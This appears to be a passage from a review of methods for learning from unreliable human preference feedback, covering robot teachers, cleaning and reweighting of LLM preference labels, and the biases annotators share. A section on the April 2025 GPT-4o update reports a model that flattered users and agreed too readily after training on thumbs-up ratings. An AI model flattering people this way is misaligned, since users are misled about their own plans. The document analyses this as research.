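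*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes an earlier method that assumes the learner knows every teacher's rationality in advance. Freedman and colleagues add a way to estimate it from data. But their rationality constant, $\beta$, can't fall below zero, so the model can't represent a reversed teacher. The closest it can come is $\beta = 0$, which would lead the learner to stop asking a teacher whose answers, once reversed, might be the best available. They also assume that all the teachers want the same thing. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using learned trust values to choose which teacher to ask, which would combine the two approaches.

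### Teachers who are reliable only in some situations

*Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, 2010) presents a model in which each annotator's reliability depends on the item, since different people may know about different parts of a subject. Czempin and colleagues also use this idea. Combining it with negative trust would handle the teacher who reverses answers about stairs. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

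Such a method would need more data, because the program would have to estimate each teacher's reliability on stairs from answers about stairs alone. It would also need a reliable majority for each type of question. If four of five teachers judge walking very well but three of the five misjudge climbing in the same way, the learned reward for climbing will still be reversed, even though the group's overall record looks good.

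### When the minority is right

A negative trust value shows that a teacher disagrees with the group, but not why. Chhan and colleagues tested a one-legged robot with 15 simulated teachers, of whom 11 wanted it to move forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two goals conflicted slightly, and the weights split the two groups near zero, with the four teachers who wanted jumping on the negative side. None of them had made a mistake, but a weighted vote would have counted their preference for a high jump as a vote against it, which is worse for them than being outvoted. Later, when the robot could do both, the two groups gave the same answers and the weights no longer separated them.

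The dissenter may also have noticed something important. Suppose a robot clearing a table breaks glasses when it moves fast, and four of five teachers watch from an angle that hides the breakage. Those four prefer the faster clip each time, while the fifth prefers the slower one. TriTrust-PBRL would give the fifth teacher negative trust, read each preference for the slower clip as a preference for the faster one, and train the robot to move faster. Keeping that teacher's trust at zero or above would waste the answers of someone who really had confused the buttons, but it would prevent the program from reversing a valid warning.

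Another option is to keep teachers with different goals in separate groups. With 150 simulated teachers, 110 who wanted speed and 40 who wanted height, Chhan and colleagues grouped the teachers by their weights and combined the answers within each group. The labels matched the majority's goal perfectly and the minority's about 99% of the time. People could then look at what each group wanted and decide what to do, instead of leaving the decision to a majority vote.

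A few known answers could also replace the assumption that the majority is right. Once the program has worked out which teachers agree, only the direction of the shared reward model is in doubt, so the designer can test that model on pairs with known answers instead of testing each teacher. If the model ranks either 90% or 10% of such pairs correctly, and its errors on them are independent, five pairs are enough to identify the direction about 99% of the time. Reversing the reward model and every trust value together could then correct the result even for the group with one reliable teacher and three reversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues list such external anchors as future work. For the robot clearing the table, the known answers would have to include a clip with a broken glass, chosen by someone who could see the glass.

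## Language models: annotators who err separately and annotators who err alike

Developers train chatbots on preferences too, and the teachers are usually paid annotators who read a prompt and two replies and pick the better one. Some developers train a reward model on these choices, as in the robot experiments. Others use DPO, which trains the language model directly with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(y_w \succ y_l) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

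Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the annotator chose, and $y_l$ is the other reply. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely than it was before this training and the other reply becomes less likely.

An annotator who presses the wrong key makes a mistake that the next annotator probably won't repeat. But if a false reply sounds confident, most annotators may prefer it, and asking more annotators won't correct the error.

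### How often labels fail a careful check

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight highly rated reward models. The table shows how many of the eight agreed with the human label.

| Reward models that agreed | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | All comparisons |
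|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the reward models contradicted the human label in about a quarter of the comparisons. Reward models also make mistakes, and may share them, so this fraction doesn't measure how often the human labels were wrong. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people re-examine 160 comparisons, 40 from each row of the table. They could also answer that both replies were good or both bad, and they explained their choices.

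When every reward model disagreed with the original label, the three people usually disagreed with it too. In one such case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. Among the cases in this group where a majority of the three people contradicted the label, 64% were clear labelling mistakes. If that share holds across the collection, these mistakes make up less than 5% of all the labels.

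Most other problems weren't mistakes of this kind. When the three people disagreed, the researchers attributed 37% of cases to different thresholds for an acceptable reply, 29% to different criteria, 28% to matters of taste, such as whether a traveller would rather go shopping or visit a zoo, and only 2% to mislabelling. When the three people called both replies bad, the usual reason was that both gave harmful advice or that both were false or irrelevant, but the original annotators had to choose one anyway.

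Annotators' preferences also depend on whether they rate two replies separately or rank them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two methods disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes many comparisons that were too ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context for even trained annotators to choose with confidence.

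### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Yeh and colleagues used their findings to design Source-Aware Cleaning, which treats different groups of labels differently.

1. If all eight reward models contradict a label, the program reverses it, because many of these labels are plain mistakes.
2. If one to three reward models agree with a label in the harmlessness comparisons, the program removes the pair, because both replies are often bad.
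3. It keeps everything else, including most of the comparisons on which people reasonably differ.

The program reverses about 7% of the labels and removes about 8%. Yeh and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the cleaned collection and another on the original. GPT-4o judged the first copy's replies at least as good as the second's on 77 of 100 test prompts. This figure includes ties, so two equally good models would also score above 50%. The trained models' accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83% with cleaning, but each model was tested on its own test set, and cleaning a test set can make it easier.

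A larger study gives less support to reversing labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and scored the resulting models with a separate reward model. The most successful method removed a comparison if at least four of six reward models contradicted its label. The next table compares removing these comparisons with reversing their labels.

| Collection | No cleaning | Remove suspect labels | Reverse suspect labels |
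|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversal did worse than no cleaning on three of the four collections. Across the five methods that had both a removal and a reversal version, removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Reversing a wrong label corrects it only if the question has a right answer, as it did in the robot experiments. If both chatbot replies are bad, or the choice is a matter of taste, reversal only replaces one arbitrary answer with another.

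### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A designer who knows how often annotators are wrong can correct for it without finding the wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduce a corrected loss, known as rDPO, for labels that someone has reversed at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w \succ y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l \succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

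$\mathcal{L}(y_w \succ y_l)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded answer, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l \succ y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite answer. Subtracting a share of the second loss cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. On average, this leaves $1-2\varepsilon$ times the loss that correct labels would have given, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ restores it to full size. The average signal from a teacher who gives verdicts is also $1-2\varepsilon$.

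| Error rate in the formula | Factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | Weight on the recorded answer's loss | Weight on the opposite answer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 40% | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 50% | undefined | none | none |
| 70% | −2.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 |

At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information, so no factor can correct them. At 70%, the factor is negative, so the formula trains the model mainly on the opposite of each recorded answer. The average signal from such a teacher is −0.4, and multiplying it by −2.5 gives 1, the same as from a perfect teacher. If the designer knows that an annotator is wrong 70% of the time, that annotator is therefore as usable as one who is wrong 30% of the time.

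Assuming a 30% error rate is dangerous when the annotator is actually wrong 70% of the time. The average weight is then $0.3 \times 1.75 - 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0$ on the true answer and $0.7 \times 1.75 - 0.3 \times 0.75 = 1$ on the false answer. The correction cancels the influence of the few correct labels, so the model trains as if every label were wrong. The filter that discarded a reversed teacher's correct labels had the same effect.

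Smaller errors in the assumed error rate matter less. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the designer assumes 30%, training works on average as if 25% were wrong. But even with the right rate, the correction is exact only on average. When the assumed rate is 40%, each label, right or wrong, initially pushes the model five times as hard as in ordinary DPO, so a small collection may not contain enough labels for the errors to cancel.

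In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, rDPO beat both ordinary DPO and a version with softened labels. It did less well when Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested it in *RE-PO* on labels with an unknown error rate. Llama 3 8B won 35% of comparisons against reference replies when trained with rDPO, compared with 43% when trained with ordinary DPO.

Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne's *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), does not need a known rate. It shrinks a label's influence towards zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly, whereas R3M only caps that influence. Hölder-DPO won 38% of comparisons in the same test, also fewer than ordinary DPO.

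### Learning how reliable each annotator is

RE-PO, the method Cao and colleagues propose, estimates the reliability of each annotator and each label during training. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model currently gives to the recorded preference, and $\eta$ the annotator's estimated chance of being right. The probability that the label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

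Suppose the model gives the recorded preference a 30% chance. Then $w$ is 79% if the annotator is right 90% of the time, 39% if they are right 60% of the time, and 10% if they are right 20% of the time. Training moves the model's 30% towards $w$, so the label raises it a lot in the first case, raises it slightly in the second, and lowers it in the third. After each batch, the program moves each annotator's estimated reliability a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of their labels.

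Crowd-BT uses the same kind of reliability estimate, but RE-PO has the advantage of a language model that has already learned a good deal about what people prefer before it sees these labels. The model's predictions therefore serve as outside evidence, and could even expose a single annotator who gives reversed answers. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge on the true values if the model's probabilities are exactly right. They also warn that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, which might make the method fail.

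They tested this with a small language model, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding random errors. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, both for one annotator and for two annotators with different error rates.

The main results come from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares a chatbot's replies with reference replies. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long replies. Mistral 7B scored 35.5% on this measure when trained with RE-PO and 28.5% with DPO. But the training data didn't include annotators' identities, so the program treated all the labels as one annotator's work. The 35.5% was also achieved with an initial reliability of 90%, and the win rate was only about 31% at 55%, 75% or 99%.

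MultiPref is a better test of the idea because it records which of 227 people gave each label. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on this dataset from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, which uses several people's answers to the same question. It applies Dawid and Skene's model to three possible answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO estimates how often each annotator gives each answer, depending on which answer is true. It then infers the most likely true answer for each pair of replies and drops the pairs it judges to be ties.

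Among the remaining pairs, RGPO gives more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable people split three to two, the pair gets a weight of 0.51 in the standard setting, more than half the 0.88 it would get from a unanimous vote.

The average reliability was 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2. This score averages an annotator's accuracy on pairs where the first reply is better, pairs where the second is better, and ties. Guessing gives 0.33, and someone who always picks the better reply but never declares a tie gets 0.67, so the figures don't mean that more than a third of the labels were wrong. The program also estimates the "true" answers itself, from the annotators' votes.

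With Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, RGPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave 36.1%. Across two collections, two language models and three training methods, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 cases, though four of the 24 other scores fell slightly.

HelpSteer2 provides less evidence about individual annotators because the dataset doesn't identify them. The researchers treated all the answers listed first as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. In one of the largest improvements on this dataset, Llama 3's raw win rate rose from 12% to 26%, which was still below the 32% it had scored before any preference training.

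### Mistakes that annotators share

RGPO infers the truth from agreement among annotators, which works when they make their mistakes separately. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs, a confident but false reply is paired with a hesitant but correct one. Each annotator picks the false reply in 80% of these pairs and is right on 90% of the others. They decide independently, but the confident tone misleads them all in the same way.

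| Type of pair | One annotator correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80% of pairs) | 90% | 99% |
| Confident but false reply (20% of pairs) | 20% | 6% |
| All pairs | 76% | 80% |

Voting removes almost all the ordinary mistakes but makes the shared ones more common. A sixth annotator with the same weakness would agree with the majority 87% of the time, although only 76% of their answers would be correct. An annotator who checked the facts and was right on 90% of both types of pair would agree only 74% of the time. A program that measures reliability by agreement with the majority would therefore rate the more accurate annotator as less reliable.

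The corrected loss has the same weakness. If the designer enters the true average error rate, 24%, the loss works well on ordinary pairs but trains the model strongly towards the false replies on the other pairs, where the error rate is 80%.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found this kind of bias in people. When language models wrote replies that varied in assertiveness, the tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. Factual accuracy also had too little influence on preference scores. The paper gives preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, so the bias can pass from the annotators to the model.

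Length can mislead people in a similar way. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* says that reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. It names as a major cause unreliable annotators, who may lack knowledge or time or have cognitive biases. Reliability-aware preference learning therefore lets the assumed reliability vary with the question, so a reward model can learn little from a layperson's choice between two proofs but a lot from the same person's choice between two greetings. The method requires some way of knowing which questions are hard to judge, and giving a misleading label less weight doesn't reveal the right answer.

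If designers already know what misleads people, they can train the reward model to correct for it. *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025) adds training examples that teach a reward model to separate the content people prefer from requirements about length. A plain penalty on long replies would be cruder, since some questions need a long answer. But a method that corrects for length doesn't correct for flattery or a confident tone.

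The committee of reward models that Yeh and colleagues used may not detect a shared bias either. If its members learned from people who favour long replies, all eight could agree with a label that rewards padding. RE-PO's starting model could have the same problem.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained soon afterwards that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes combined had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

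Before the release, the new model's results on the standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

The ratings may have accurately reflected what users enjoyed. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the plan, and many others would do the same. The trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the reward. The expert testers' doubts were closer to outside evidence, and a test that counted how often the model endorsed bad plans would have been too.

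### When disagreement isn't a mistake

The opposite risk is treating a difference of opinion as a mistake. Suppose six in ten people want a chatbot to answer a medical question directly, and four in ten want it to ask about symptoms first. A majority label records this split as a preference for direct answers, while a filter that removes contested pairs leaves the model with no guidance on which response to give.

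Simple vote-counting treated 12% of the pairs as ties on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. RGPO treated 29% as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, and dropped them. Huang, Zong and colleagues call the dropped pairs inconsistent and noisy. Some surely were, but an inferred tie can also come from two groups with strong, opposite preferences. AlpacaEval 2 measures only whether a judge prefers the model's replies overall, so its scores can't show whether the model lost anything those groups cared about.

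Estimating reliability can also make an annotator's disagreement on one topic reduce their influence on unrelated questions. In RE-PO's formula, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 90% multiplies the odds that the recorded preference is correct by 9. At 60%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. If someone's score falls to 60% because they consistently want more cautious medical advice, their label will also have little weight when they notice a false date in a history answer. If their score fell below 50%, the program would learn the opposite of their preferences, as TriTrust-PBRL does with a dissenting teacher.

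Some unusual answers do not express a value, however. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often answer without holding a real opinion, form preferences on the spot or understand the same question differently. They argue that researchers should establish whether an answer measures a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

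Keeping every conflicting label also causes problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text formatting. Recording what each preference was about helped avoid this. A label that marked a reply as better for someone who wanted a quick answer then wouldn't contradict one that favoured a careful answer.

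Yeh and colleagues suggest letting annotators say that both replies are bad, asking them to recheck a label when every reward model contradicts it, and assigning more annotators to comparisons where the models disagree. Rechecking can help separate accidental labels from deliberate ones. Someone who pressed the wrong key will usually change their answer, while someone who wants the chatbot to ask about symptoms first will probably repeat it and explain why.
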